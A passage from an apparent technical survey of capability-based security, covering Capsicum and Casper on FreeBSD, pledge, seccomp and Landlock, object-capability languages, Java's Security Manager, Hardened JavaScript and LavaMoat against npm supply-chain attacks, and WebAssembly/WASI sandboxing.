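repeat:
    packet = read(device)
    print(interpret(packet))
```

Watson and colleagues first added only two lines to `tcpdump`, a call to `cap_enter` and a check that it had succeeded. They then used a tool that lists a process's descriptors and found that `tcpdump` could still read from the user's terminal, so an attacker could have captured key presses. They limited the three standard descriptors with six more lines (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010, *Introducing Capsicum*).

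An attacker who takes control of `tcpdump` while it is interpreting a packet can still read captured traffic and print false output. The attacker can also use up processor time and memory, which Capsicum does not limit. But the attacker cannot open the user's documents or connect to another computer.

The change also stopped `tcpdump` from looking up the names of the computers whose addresses appear in packets. The system library that does this doesn't read its configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, or contact a name server until the program first looks up a name. By then `tcpdump` was in capability mode, so the kernel refused both requests.

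Many libraries postpone such work to make programs start faster, and they do it in scattered pieces of code that the programmer may never have read. Watson and colleagues fixed `tcpdump` by having it send its DNS queries to a separate program outside the sandbox. CloudABI, a later Unix programming interface, instead left out calls that depend on global names, so code using them would not compile.

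### Casper

FreeBSD developed the `tcpdump` repair into Casper, a library that runs helper processes for sandboxed programs. Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, shows how a program can use its network service:

1. Before entering capability mode, the program opens a channel to the service.
2. It limits the channel, for example to looking up the address of `freebsd.org` on port 80.
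3. It enters capability mode.
4. It calls `cap_getaddrinfo` in place of the usual `getaddrinfo`. The library sends the name of the command and its arguments through the channel.
5. The service, which is outside the program's sandbox, looks up the address and returns it. For some other commands, it returns a descriptor.

If the programmer skips step 2, the sandboxed program can use everything the service offers. Each Casper service is a deputy with authority that its client lacks, so the sandbox can be no stricter than the limits on its channels.

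The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum* lists early Casper services for network name lookup, user and group lookup, random numbers, and `sysctl`. FreeBSD's `tcpdump` at first entered capability mode only when the user turned off name lookup. With Casper, it could print names while staying in the sandbox.

### Measurements from 2010

The rights checks added about 0.06 microseconds to each call that used a restricted descriptor. This slowed `fstat`, which does little besides inspect a descriptor, by about 10 percent, and a read of 10,000 bytes by about 4 percent. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds. Watson and colleagues could not measure any slowdown in `tcpdump` as a whole.

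The compression program `gzip` needed more work, because it opens files throughout its run. Watson and colleagues left the code that opens files outside the sandbox and moved the compression and decompression code, which had had security holes in earlier versions, into a separate sandboxed process. For each file, the main program sends this process one descriptor for input and one for output. The change added 409 lines, or 16 percent, mostly to pass requests between the two processes. It added 2.37 milliseconds to each run, regardless of the file's size. With random data, the run times of the two versions came within 5 percent of each other at about 512 kilobytes.

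At first the new `gzip` seemed faster than the original, but only because of a bug. The programmers had forgotten to send the user's chosen compression level, which was stored in a global variable, to the new process. The compiler reported no error because the variable existed in both processes.

Like `cat`, `gzip` needs only two descriptors in a pipeline, so a shell could sandbox it without changing it, as Mark Seaborn had proposed with a shell called Plash. But when `gzip` runs on named files, it does other work that needs the user's authority, and moving that work into the shell could be just as awkward.

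Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, was the largest test. It already ran the code that interprets web pages in separate processes called renderers. Watson and colleagues compared six ways of sandboxing them:

| System and mechanism | Lines of code or policy | Weakness they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access lists | 22,350 | Network connections and many USB sticks stay open to the renderer |
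| Linux `chroot`, which confines a process to one directory | 605 | The network stays open, and starting the sandbox needs superuser rights |
| macOS Seatbelt | 560 | Rights are broad, in a policy separate from the program |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | All renderers share one policy, which lets them read everything in `/etc` |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | Renderers can read any file, and the code includes over 1,000 lines of assembly |
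| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | No separate policy exists for tools to analyse |

The Capsicum version took two days. These figures come from Capsicum's designers, who were comparing their own prototype with other people's work. They acknowledged that 100 lines were enough only because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes and written the code to pass messages between them. The `gzip` result is a better guide to the work needed for a program without such divisions.

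### What FreeBSD adopted

*Capsicum* (Edge, 2012) reported that FreeBSD 9.0 included the kernel part of Capsicum as an experimental feature, but no programs that used it. Capsicum was on by default from version 10.0. The Cambridge laboratory's list from around that time has 13 programs that used it, among them `tcpdump`, the simple text filter `uniq`, and several network services. One of these services collects audit records from other machines. Its receiving process can add to the records in one directory but cannot change those already stored. By 2017 FreeBSD's developers had also converted bhyve, FreeBSD's program for running virtual machines.

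The Capsicum sandbox for Chromium did not ship. Gudka (2014), in *Status of sandbox/Capsicum support in the Chromium FreeBSD port*, noted that Watson's patches had not gone into the main browser and offered to help revive them. Daroussin (2016), in *Chromium sandboxing on FreeBSD*, wrote that neither Chromium nor FreeBSD had integrated them. Chromium's developers had accepted almost none of FreeBSD's changes, so FreeBSD volunteers were maintaining 395 patches to make the browser run.

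An outside contributor, sigsys (2023), tried again with a basic patch for renderers, saying in *www/chromium* that it seemed to work and "should be better than nothing". However, the 2025 sandbox code in FreeBSD's version of Iridium, a browser derived from Chromium, contains no call to `cap_enter`. It lowers a memory limit and runs any extra set-up routine it receives. The code in FreeBSD's version of Electron, a Chromium-based framework for desktop programs, does the same. Firefox has not adopted Capsicum either. *Implement sandboxing on FreeBSD with Capsicum*, a request that val opened with a partly finished patch, was still open and unassigned in 2025.

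Developers also ported Capsicum to Linux but later abandoned the port. *Capsicum User Space Tests*, a guide in FreeBSD's 2026 source code, lists FreeBSD as the only current system with Capsicum. The tests had moved to an independent project so that developers could compare systems, but they are now back in FreeBSD.

In 2023 the FreeBSD Foundation wrote that efforts to convert programs had faded, and gave three reasons. Developers had trouble finding which actions would break the rules of capability mode. They could not open files in advance if the program did not yet have their names. They also had to understand a program thoroughly before they could start converting it.

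The system's logging service, `syslogd`, shows the second difficulty. It reads a configuration file that lists its log files, so it could open them at startup. But an administrator can make it reread the configuration at any time, and the new version may list other logs. The Foundation proposed dividing `syslogd` into two processes, one that runs in the sandbox and writes the logs, and another that reads the configuration and sends the first process new descriptors. It planned similar work on the time service and several file-sharing services, some of which run as the superuser.

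The Foundation hired Freeland as an intern to make conversion easier. By 2025 a programmer could run a program under FreeBSD's tracing tool, `ktrace`, and get a list of the actions that capability mode would forbid. This addresses the first complaint but leaves the redesign to the programmer. FreeBSD also took part in a funded security audit of Capsicum in 2024, and in June 2026 it added capability-mode checks to the calls that read and set process priorities.

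### Pledge, unveil, seccomp and Landlock

Other Unix-like systems have asked less of the programmer, usually by letting programs keep global names and restricting what they can do with them.

| Mechanism | What the programmer must know | What the programmer must change |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Every resource that the program and its libraries will need, and when | Open resources early, use Casper, or split the program |
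| OpenBSD `pledge` | Which broad kinds of operation remain after start-up | Add a call that lists them |
| OpenBSD `unveil` | Which paths the program will use | Add a call for each path, then lock the list |
| Linux seccomp filters | Which system calls the program and its libraries make on each type of processor | Write a filter and keep it up to date |
| Linux Landlock | Which directories, files and, on newer kernels, network ports the program will use | Build a set of rules and apply it to the process |

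OpenBSD introduced `pledge` in 2016. A program that pledges `stdio` and `rpath`, for example, can use open descriptors and read files, and the kernel stops it if it tries anything else. Anderson, who helped design Capsicum, agreed that `pledge` was simple to use but argued in 2017 that its categories were too broad for complex programs. A program that needs `wpath` to write one private file can also write to any other file its user can write to. Freeland made the same objection, calling the categories "privilege silos".

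Anderson also pointed out that a pledge lapsed when the program used its permission to start another program. OpenBSD has since partly addressed both problems. A second argument to `pledge` can restrict the programs that a process starts, and `unveil`, added in 2018, hides every path the program has not listed.

Seccomp began in 2005 as a mode in which a process could do little except read and write files that were already open. Modern seccomp runs a small filter program before each system call. Its flexibility makes mistakes easy. Anderson gave the example of a filter that restricts `open` but allows `openat`, which can do the same thing. Filtering by file name is also unreliable, because the name may refer to a different file after the check. Landlock, which Linux added in 2021, checks file access deeper in the kernel, after the system has found the file. A process can use Landlock without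 superuser rights, and cannot remove the restrictions once they apply.

None of these four mechanisms joins a name to the right to use it, so they do not prevent confused deputies. But they are much easier to add to existing programs, and two of them have spread widely. OpenBSD's developers have added `pledge` to most of the programs that come with it. On Linux, Chromium uses seccomp filters together with namespaces, which give a process its own private view of files, processes or the network. Docker, which is widely used to run programs in isolated containers, also applies a seccomp filter by default. Landlock is newer, and fewer programs use it.

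## Object-capability programming languages

Capsicum, `pledge` and the other Unix mechanisms restrict a whole process, but a process usually contains code from many authors. A photo viewer may include one library to decode images and another to write a log, and each library can use every file and connection that the viewer can. A programming language can divide authority more finely, because it controls how one piece of code refers to another.

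### The rules

Object-oriented programs already consist of objects that hold references to each other and send messages. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, explained that such a language becomes an object-capability language if its designers remove every other way for objects to affect each other or the outside world. That takes three rules:

- Programs cannot forge references. C++ breaks this rule because a program can turn any integer into a pointer.
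- Objects hide their state. Other code can reach an object's private variables only by sending the object a message.
- Nothing that all code can reach gives access to files, networks or changeable data. A program therefore cannot gain access to the disk just by importing a library.

Under these rules, an object called Bob can get a reference to another object, Carol, in only three ways once the program is running. Bob can create Carol. A third object, Alice, which already has a reference to Carol, can create Bob and include that reference in Bob's initial state. Or Alice can send Bob the reference in a message, if Alice has references to both.

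Java and Smalltalk prevent forgery but break the third rule. Both have static variables, which belong to a class rather than to any one object, so one object can store a reference there for any other to read. Miller added the condition that code loaded by a running program must start with only the references that program supplies. Java does not meet this condition either.

### A logger with one file

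The following program uses a logging library that it does not trust:

```
# in the logging library
function make_logger(out):
    return object:
        on log(message):
            out.append(message)

# in the main program
function append_only(file):
    return object:
        on append(text):
            file.write_at_end(text)

function main(directory):
    file = directory.open("app.log")
    logger = make_logger(append_only(file))
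    logger.log("started")
```

The language's runtime gives `main` a reference to one directory. `main` opens the log file, wraps it in an object that can only append to it, and passes that object to the library. The library can write false entries or fill the disk with long ones. It cannot read the log, erase earlier entries, open another file or contact a server, because it has no reference that allows those actions.

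In most languages the library would open the file by name and need much wider access, as `cp` does. The capability version is also easier to review. To check that nobody who holds only the wrapper can erase an entry, a reviewer needs to read only the few lines of `append_only`, not the library.

### E

E is a language designed around these rules. Electric Communities developed it and released it as open source when the company's business plans changed. Marc Stiegler used it to build CapDesk, a desktop meant to be safe from viruses, and a web browser called the DarpaBrowser.

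E programs also needed existing Java libraries, which did not follow object-capability rules. E's developers therefore had to decide which methods programs could safely use, a process called *taming*. In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble checked the list of allowed methods as part of a security review of the DarpaBrowser. They found that it included a number of methods that gave programs too much authority (Mettler, Wagner and Close, *Joe-E*, 2010). E remained a research language, though its design influenced several later projects.

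### Joe-E

Mettler and his co-authors took the other route and restricted a language that programmers already knew. Every Joe-E program is a valid Java program, so it works with ordinary Java compilers and debuggers. A separate checker reads each source file and rejects features that break the rules:

| Java feature | What hostile code could do with it | Joe-E's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Native methods | Run machine code that ignores Java's memory safety | Programs cannot define them |
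| Reflection | Read another object's private variables | Programs get only a safe version |
| Static variables | Leave a reference where any code can find it | They may hold only data that never changes |
| Exceptions | Carry a capability to code that should not have it | They may contain only data that never changes |
| Catching system errors, and `finally` blocks | Exhaust memory while another object is half updated, then exploit that object | No Joe-E code may run after such an error |
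| `finalize` methods | Recover an object that its constructor had rejected | Programs cannot define them |

An exception can leak a capability unnoticed. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob passes a private capability to Chuck. If Chuck throws an exception that contains the capability and Bob does not catch it, the exception reaches Alice and gives her the capability.

Java's standard library needed taming too. For example, a `File` object should give access only to one file, or to one directory and its contents. But its `getParentFile` method returns the directory above, so a program could move up from any file to the root directory. Mettler and colleagues left that method out. They also replaced the constructor that opens a named file inside a given directory, because it accepts any path on the disk if the directory argument is null. Their wrapper checks for null first. They saw the need for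 taming as a substantial weakness of their approach, since the work is slow and a single mistake can undo the protection.

In Joe-E, a method's declared types can serve as a security policy. Suppose an image viewer gives each file-format plug-in an array of bytes and accepts only an array of pixels in return, and Joe-E's checker confirms that the plug-in has no changeable state. The plug-in then cannot send the picture to anyone or remember it when it decodes the next one. It can still return the wrong picture, and it may never finish, because Joe-E does not limit processor time or memory.

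Most of Joe-E's checks happen before the program runs, so they do not slow it down. The largest test was Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose owners do not trust each other. It had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java, and the Java code needed a full review because it could break any of Joe-E's guarantees. Mettler and colleagues also reported converting an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. They found the restrictions manageable, but they already knew how to design with capabilities and thought that most programmers would need training. They did not measure how much review time Joe-E saved. Joe-E was meant for new code, and it too remained a research project.

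Programmers at Microsoft had a similar experience with Midori, an experimental operating system written in a language without mutable static variables. Even reading the time required a reference to a clock object. Duffy, who worked on Midori, recalls that programmers took time to learn the style. An object that needed 15 capabilities had an unwieldy constructor, and people tended to pass capabilities around in "big bags", which gives the recipient more capabilities than it needs. Midori got little use outside Microsoft, so Duffy could not say how secure it was in practice.

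### Java's Security Manager

Java itself handled untrusted code differently. Its first version treated local code as trusted and applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, as untrusted. The Security Manager let local code use files and the network but denied applets that access. Java 1.2 replaced this division with least privilege. Each body of code started without permissions, and a policy file granted it specific ones, such as reading a certain directory.

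A trusted library may act for an untrusted caller, so checking only the library's permissions would invite confused deputies. The Security Manager instead inspected the *call stack*, the record of which method had called which. Suppose an application without permission to read files asks for the local time:

1. The application calls the time library.
2. The library has to read Java's time-zone file, so it calls `doPrivileged` to state that it is using its own permission.
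3. The file-reading code asks the Security Manager for approval.
4. The Security Manager goes back through the stack, checking the permissions of each method's code, and stops at the library because of `doPrivileged`.
5. All the code up to that point may read the file, so the read succeeds.

Without step 2, the search would have continued to the application and failed. Stack inspection would therefore have stopped Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file for a user without access to it, unless the compiler had claimed its own permission for that write. But `doPrivileged` resembles Tymshare's call for switching between authorities, and the programmer has to use it correctly wherever code claims its own permission.

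Maintaining Java's Security Manager took a great deal of work. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable it, reports that over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to claim their own permissions. Java's developers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind, although it was off by default and very few applications turned it on.

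An earlier proposal, *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), gave three reasons why so few applications used the Security Manager. First, turning it on meant listing every permission the application needed, so developers could not, for instance, restrict only file reading. Second, if a library did not use `doPrivileged`, the application calling it needed the library's permissions too. Third, the checks were often unacceptably slow. Many developers simply granted every permission. Mullan also wrote that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.

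In 2021, Java 17 began issuing warnings that the Security Manager would be removed, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of them. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in March 2025. Mullan and Buckley recommended using containers and operating-system mechanisms such as seccomp instead, which restrict the whole Java process.

The failure of Java's stack inspection is stronger evidence against separate policy files than against object capabilities, because a Joe-E program grants authority in its own code and does not search the stack. Still, Mettler and colleagues had expected Java's method to suit existing programs better than theirs, and developers seldom used it even for those programs.

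### Freezing JavaScript

JavaScript needed such protection more, because web pages often run code from several companies at once. Google's Caja let a page include untrusted content by translating ordinary JavaScript into Cajita, its object-capability subset of the language. ADsafe, a stricter subset, let a site check advertisements without rewriting them. Google archived Caja in 2021.

Hardened JavaScript, also called SES, runs ordinary code without translating it, as long as the code follows JavaScript's strict mode. The hard part is that all code in a page shares the same built-in objects. For example, every array gets its `push` method, which adds an item, from one common object. A hostile package can replace that method with one that also keeps a copy of each item. When another package adds a capability to a list, the hostile package receives it even though no one sent it a message.

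Hardened JavaScript's `lockdown` function freezes the built-in objects so that no code can change them, which can break older libraries that deliberately modify them. A program can then create *compartments*, each with its own set of global names. According to Hardened JavaScript's page on the npm package registry, a compartment starts without `fetch`, the function for contacting servers, or any other access to the outside. Its creator can add what the code needs. The blockchain company Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask both use Hardened JavaScript.

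### Attacks through packages

A JavaScript application may use hundreds of packages from npm, many of which its developers did not choose, because packages depend on other packages. Normally, every package runs with the application's full authority. In September 2025, attackers posing as npm support tricked one maintainer into giving them access to an account. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that the attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages, which stayed available for about two hours. One was chalk, which adds colour to text. In a web page with a cryptocurrency wallet, the malicious code replaced `fetch` and changed the addresses in payments to send the money to the attackers.

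MetaMask's developers had built LavaMoat to limit attacks of this kind. LavaMoat puts each package in its own compartment, and a policy file lists the global functions and other packages that each package may use. LavaMoat can generate a first version of this file for the developer to edit, so existing applications do not need rewriting. MetaMask uses LavaMoat for its own packages, and OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps* describes how LavaMoat also forms one layer of the sandbox for the wallet's plug-ins.

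In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici ran the malicious version of chalk under LavaMoat with a policy generated from the previous, clean version. The policy allowed chalk only to read two properties that identify the browser. The attack failed with an error as soon as it tried to replace `fetch`, which LavaMoat had frozen. Even without LavaMoat, the attack did little harm; the thieves had only about $1,000 after two days.

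Limits on running packages would not have stopped ChainDrop, a worm that began spreading on August 4, 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library, and added code that stole passwords and access tokens. The worm used stolen tokens to infect other packages. Muncaster (2026) counted more than 430 in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar reported more than 1,300 the same day in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The infected versions of keyv and its related packages had valid signatures because the attackers had published them through the project's usual build system.

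*NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) explains that the code ran during installation, so it could steal a developer's tokens before the application started. The defence at that stage is to block packages' install scripts. LavaMoat has a separate tool for this, and npm began blocking them by default in version 12. That version came out on July 8, less than four weeks before the attack, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026).

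Some attackers avoided install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a fake copy of a package for keeping data in sorted order. When an application stored an item, the malicious code ran, sent details of the computer to the attackers and downloaded more code. The package recorded millions of downloads, and the attackers may have made about €230,000.

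Sorting data does not require a network, so a per-package policy could have stopped this attack. But indexed-btree never had a clean version from which to generate a policy, and Obici warns that a policy generated while a malicious package is installed may let the attack through. A developer would have had to notice and deny the sorting package's request for network access.

Per-package policies also help less when a package has a good reason to use the network. Obici shows a policy that gives a package of Ethereum utilities the whole `fetch` function, so an attacker who took over that package could send data to any server the browser allowed. An object-capability program could instead give the package a wrapper that contacts only one server, but somebody would have to write that wrapper.

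OtterSec's *Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reported two flaws in LavaMoat, one in the tool that bundles packages together and the other in the browser protections. Combined, they let a malicious package escape its policy completely. A fix for the first was available within two days, but OtterSec thought the complexity of JavaScript in browsers would keep making such defences difficult. The company found further flaws in a later audit of another LavaMoat tool.

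### Permissions for a whole process

Deno and Node, two programs that run JavaScript outside a browser, offer a simpler form of control. Deno starts a program without access to files or the network, and the user grants access with flags. For example, `--allow-read=data` permits reading one directory and `--allow-net=example.com` permits connections to one server. Node gives a program full access by default. Starting it with `--permission` restricts that access, and further flags restore particular kinds.

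Deno's and Node's flags apply to all the code in the process. If an application must read a secret key and contact a server, every package in it can do both, including one that only colours text. But Deno's flags can name a single server, which is narrower than a LavaMoat policy that grants all of `fetch`. A developer can use both kinds of limit in server code, but Deno's and Node's flags would not have helped against the malicious version of chalk, which attacked wallets in the browser.

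## WebAssembly's imports and handles

LavaMoat's policies and Deno's flags are for JavaScript, but WebAssembly can isolate code written in C, Rust, Go and many other languages. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. A compiler translates a program into WebAssembly, and a program called a *runtime* then translates that into the processor's instructions. As the *Introduction* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, explains, WebAssembly's main purpose is to run fast programs on the web, but it has no web-specific features, so other hosts can use it too.

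### What a module can reach

A WebAssembly *module* normally has its own memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. Its instructions can do arithmetic, read and write that memory, and call functions, but none of them opens a file or contacts a server. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core standard deliberately leaves all contact with the outside to the *host*, the program that runs the module. A module lists the outside functions it needs, called its *imports*, and the host supplies them when it starts the module.

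For example, a module that counts words might have this outline:

```
module word_counter:
    memory: 65,536 bytes
    import log(position, length)
    export count(position, length) -> number
```

The host copies a text into the module's memory and calls `count` with the text's position and length. The module returns a number, and it can write to the host's log. It cannot read a file or send the text to a server, because it has no function that does either.

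A WebAssembly module can only call functions by their numbers in lists that the runtime checks, much as a process in Dennis and Van Horn's design could only refer to capabilities by their positions in its C-list. The module therefore can't get around limits on what it may call by jumping to code elsewhere in memory, as a program on an ordinary processor might. A memory address is likewise a position in the module's own memory, and the runtime stops the module if it tries to use an address past the end. *Security*, a guide on WebAssembly's official website, adds that a running module cannot read or change its compiled instructions.

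A module without imports therefore has almost no authority. It can return answers and use up processor time and memory. But each function it imports from the host gives it whatever authority that function has. If the host supplied a function that opened any file by name, the module could reach as many files as `cp` can.

### Opening a file under WASI

In a browser, JavaScript supplies the imports. Elsewhere, without a standard, each host would have to define its own functions for files and clocks, and a module written for one host would not run on another. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) announced a standard set of functions, the WebAssembly System Interface, with portability and security as its main principles.

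WASI took much of its design from CloudABI, a Unix programming interface that was built on Capsicum and kept every program in capability mode from the start. The documentation of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, describes WASI as "directly derived from CloudABI". *CloudABI and its successor, WebAssembly WASI* (Kortela, 2020) quotes a notice from the CloudABI project that it was no longer maintained.

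Under an early version of WASI's design principles, a program should not be able to get access to a file just by giving its name. It must receive a handle from someone else or derive one from a handle it already has. The usual starting point is a directory that the host opens in advance. For instance, a small runtime for the Erlang language, available from the package registry Hex, lets the host grant read-only access to the directory `/srv/app/data` under the name `/data`. With such a grant, a C program compiled for WASI 0.1, the first version, could read a file as follows:

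1. The host opens `/srv/app/data` and puts it in the module's table of descriptors as number 3, with the name `/data`. It then starts the module.
2. The program calls C's ordinary `open` function with the path `/data/june.txt`.
3. The C library inside the module finds that descriptor 3 has the name `/data`. It calls the imported function `path_open` with the number 3 and the rest of the path, `june.txt`.
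4. The runtime looks up descriptor 3, finds `june.txt` beneath that directory, opens it, and returns a new descriptor, 4.
5. The program calls `fd_read` with the number 4 to read the file.

At step 4 the runtime refuses a path such as `../keys.txt`, or a link that leads out of the directory. If the program tries to open `/etc/passwd`, the library finds no directory with a matching name, so it has no descriptor to pass to `path_open`. The Erlang runtime uses one error code for access the host never granted and another for access the operating system refused, so a programmer can tell which permission to fix.

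The library's search at step 3 lets old programs run unchanged, but it also brings back the confused deputy problem. Suppose Tymshare had compiled its Fortran compiler to WebAssembly and granted it two directories, SYSX for its own records and another for the user's files. If a user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file in SYSX, the library would find SYSX in its list and use that descriptor. WASI would keep the compiler away from the rest of the disk, but Tymshare would still lose its billing records unless the compiler took an open file instead of a file name.

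### Components and borrowed handles

Functions in a plain module can exchange only numbers. To pass a string, two modules have to share a memory and agree on where the string starts and how long it is. Each module can then read and change everything else in that memory.

The *component model* removes the need to share memory. A *component* usually contains one or more modules and keeps their memory private. Components can exchange strings, lists and records through function calls, and the runtime copies these values between them. Each component also has a *world*, which lists its imports and exports and their types. *The WebAssembly Component Model*, a guide from the Bytecode Alliance, the industry group that develops Wasmtime, gives the example of a component that interprets search patterns and imports nothing. A user can tell from its world alone that it does not read files or send the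 patterns to a server.

Components use handles to refer to resources such as open files. A function's type specifies whether it takes an *owned* or a *borrowed* handle. A caller that passes an owned handle gives the resource away, as a Zircon process does when it sends a handle. Passing a borrowed handle lends the resource only until the function returns.

Borrowing is a simple form of revocation. Alice can lend Bob a file for one call without creating a forwarder. However, the loan does not cover other handles that Bob gets by using the borrowed one. WASI's `open-at` function, which opens a file in a directory, returns an owned handle. If Alice lends Bob a directory, he can open a file in it and keep the file after the loan ends. A membrane would let Alice revoke that file too, but the component model does not add one automatically.

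### A plug-in that can contact one site

A component's imports work the same way whether the host or another component supplies them. A programmer can therefore put a component between a program and the host to give the program a weaker version of an interface. *Link-time Virtualization*, an example from the component model's documentation, shows a parent component that starts a child with a virtual filesystem. The child cannot reach the real filesystem that the parent imports.

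The same method can limit network access. Suppose a calendar application runs another company's weather plug-in, which gets forecasts from `api.weather.example`. The current version of WASI has a function called `send`, which takes a web request and returns the site's response. If the application connected the plug-in to the host's `send` directly, the plug-in could contact any server the host allowed. The application's developer instead writes a small filter:

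```
component one_site:
    import send as real_send
    export send(request):
        if request.scheme is not "https": fail
        if request.host is not "api.weather.example": fail
        return real_send(request)
```

The application then connects the parts:

```
filter = start(one_site, send = host.send)
plugin = start(weather, send = filter.send)
```

When the plug-in calls `send`, the call goes to the filter. The plug-in cannot call `real_send`, because only the filter imports that function. This is attenuation, like the read-only wrapper around a file, except that the plug-in's author can use any language that compiles to a component and does not need to know about the filter. The filter limits the plug-in to one server, a restriction that LavaMoat's policy for the Ethereum package lacked.

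The developer has to check three other things:

- The plug-in must have no other way onto the network, such as WASI's lower-level functions for connections. The developer can check this by reading the component's list of imports before running it.
- The host's `send` must return redirects to the plug-in instead of following them, or the weather site could redirect a request to another server without the filter checking it.
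- The plug-in should receive only the data it needs, such as a town and a date. The filter does not stop it from sending the user's appointments to the weather site.

### Where the protection stops

According to *Security* on WASI.dev, the standard's official website, code under WASI starts without access to the outside, and the host decides what to grant. Careless grants can undo most of the protection. For a user who runs a photo converter on many folders, granting the whole home directory once is easier than listing the folders each time, but it lets the converter read the user's private keys and email, as an ordinary program could.

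A program may also import more than it needs. A language's standard library may import functions for files and network connections even when the program uses neither. The host must then supply something for each import, even if it is just a function that always fails, and a reviewer cannot tell from the list of imports which ones the program needs. The Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026) proposes optional imports to address this.

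WASI's designers have also made one interface less strict. In WASI 0.2, a program had to present a `network` handle and an address to open a connection. Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* shows that the new version needs only the address, because the host grants network access to the component as a whole. Programmers no longer have to pass the handle through every function that might need it. But any library inside the component can now open a connection without one, so the component's code has ambient authority over whatever network the host grants. WASI.dev's statement that code under WASI has no ambient authority is still true between a component and its host, but no longer true of network access within the component.

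Memory errors can also occur inside a module. The runtime checks that each access stays within the module's memory, but it doesn't check that the access stays within a particular object, which CHERI can do. A C program that writes past the end of a buffer can therefore overwrite whatever comes next. An attacker cannot add new instructions this way, but may be able to redirect a call to another function in the same module. The program also stores its handles as ordinary numbers, so the attacker may be able to replace one with the number of another handle that the program holds. A developer can limit the damage by putting risky code, such as an image decoder, in a separate component without imports.

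Finally, all these limits depend on the runtime. In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as they had announced in all of 2025. Two were critical and allowed a module to escape its sandbox. The developers found 11 of the 12 with tools based on large language models, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026).

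One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on 64-bit Arm processors. Julia's *Wasmtime*, a security notice from the Julia language project, explains that the compiled code could calculate an address twice and get different results. The code checked one result against the limits of the module's memory but used the other, so a hostile module could pass the check and then read or write the host's memory.

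Researchers had formally verified the part of Cranelift that contained the flaw, but nobody had updated their model to cover changes in Wasmtime 32. Once the developers updated the model, they found the same flaw through verification. Neither critical flaw affected programs that used Cranelift on Intel and AMD processors, the most common arrangement in production.

WASI.dev calls WASI's sandbox "stronger than typical OS-level process isolation" because its limits apply regardless of what the host process is allowed to do. But a module that escapes the sandbox this way has all the host process's authority. It is therefore safer to restrict the host process too, for example with seccomp or Capsicum.

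### Standards and users in late 2026

WebAssembly's core is an established standard, and W3C's March 2026 text describes version 3.0. WASI is less settled, and WASI.dev's *Releases* lists all its interfaces as proposals. Those for files, network connections, web requests, clocks, random numbers and command-line programs have reached the third of five phases, but the standards group has not yet defined the last two phases.

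WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, moved the standard onto the component model. Version 0.3.0 followed on June 11, 2026, according to WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3*, and improved how components wait for slow operations. An earlier plan, WASI.dev's *Roadmap*, put its release around November 2025 and a candidate for version 1.0 in 2026. By November 2026 the current release was 0.3.2.

WASI 1.0 has to wait for version 1.0 of the component model, which needs built-in support in at least two browser engines. Mozilla has published performance experiments and Chrome's developers have opened a discussion, but the Bytecode Alliance wrote that neither had made a commitment. In July 2026, W3C proposed a new charter for the group that turns WebAssembly proposals into formal standards. *Proposed Charter for the WebAssembly Working Group* (Jia, 2026) lists three additions to the group's work, none of them about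 WASI or components.

Most compilers and related tools still target WASI 0.2. WASI.dev's *Languages* notes that the tools for C and C++ did not yet support 0.3, and that Go's official compiler produces modules for 0.1. More runtimes support 0.1 than the later versions, and WASI.dev describes it as widely used in production, although its official status is "legacy".

WASI is used mainly where one company's software has to run code from another. WASI.dev's *Introduction* mentions plug-ins, custom functions in databases, embedded controllers, and "serverless" functions, which are small programs that a cloud company runs for its customers on demand. Cloudflare, for example, announced support for WASI on Workers, its serverless platform. Before that, customers who wanted a WebAssembly program to read or send data had to write that part in JavaScript and import it into the module.

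## Capabilities sent across a network

A WebAssembly runtime can guard handles because the module has no access to the table where the runtime keeps them. Two computers on a network usually share no kernel or runtime to protect capabilities this way. A server receives only bits, and any computer can send it any bits. A capability in a message therefore has to be either an unguessable secret or an unforgeable statement, such as a digitally signed certificate.

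Both are easy to copy. Miller and colleagues' real-world example of capabilities as keys was SPKI, a system of signed certificates that each name a resource and the kind of access permitted.

### Addresses that work as keys

The simplest network capability is a web address with a long random part, like the "unlisted" link to a photo album. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* explains that anyone who has such an address gets access without logging in, and can easily pass it on. Close's *Web-key* proposed a convention for these addresses so that web applications could safely use one another's data. The IETF suggested such addresses as one defence against cross-site request forgery.

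Guessing is hopeless if the random part is long enough. With 128 random bits, an attacker who tried a billion addresses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find a particular one.

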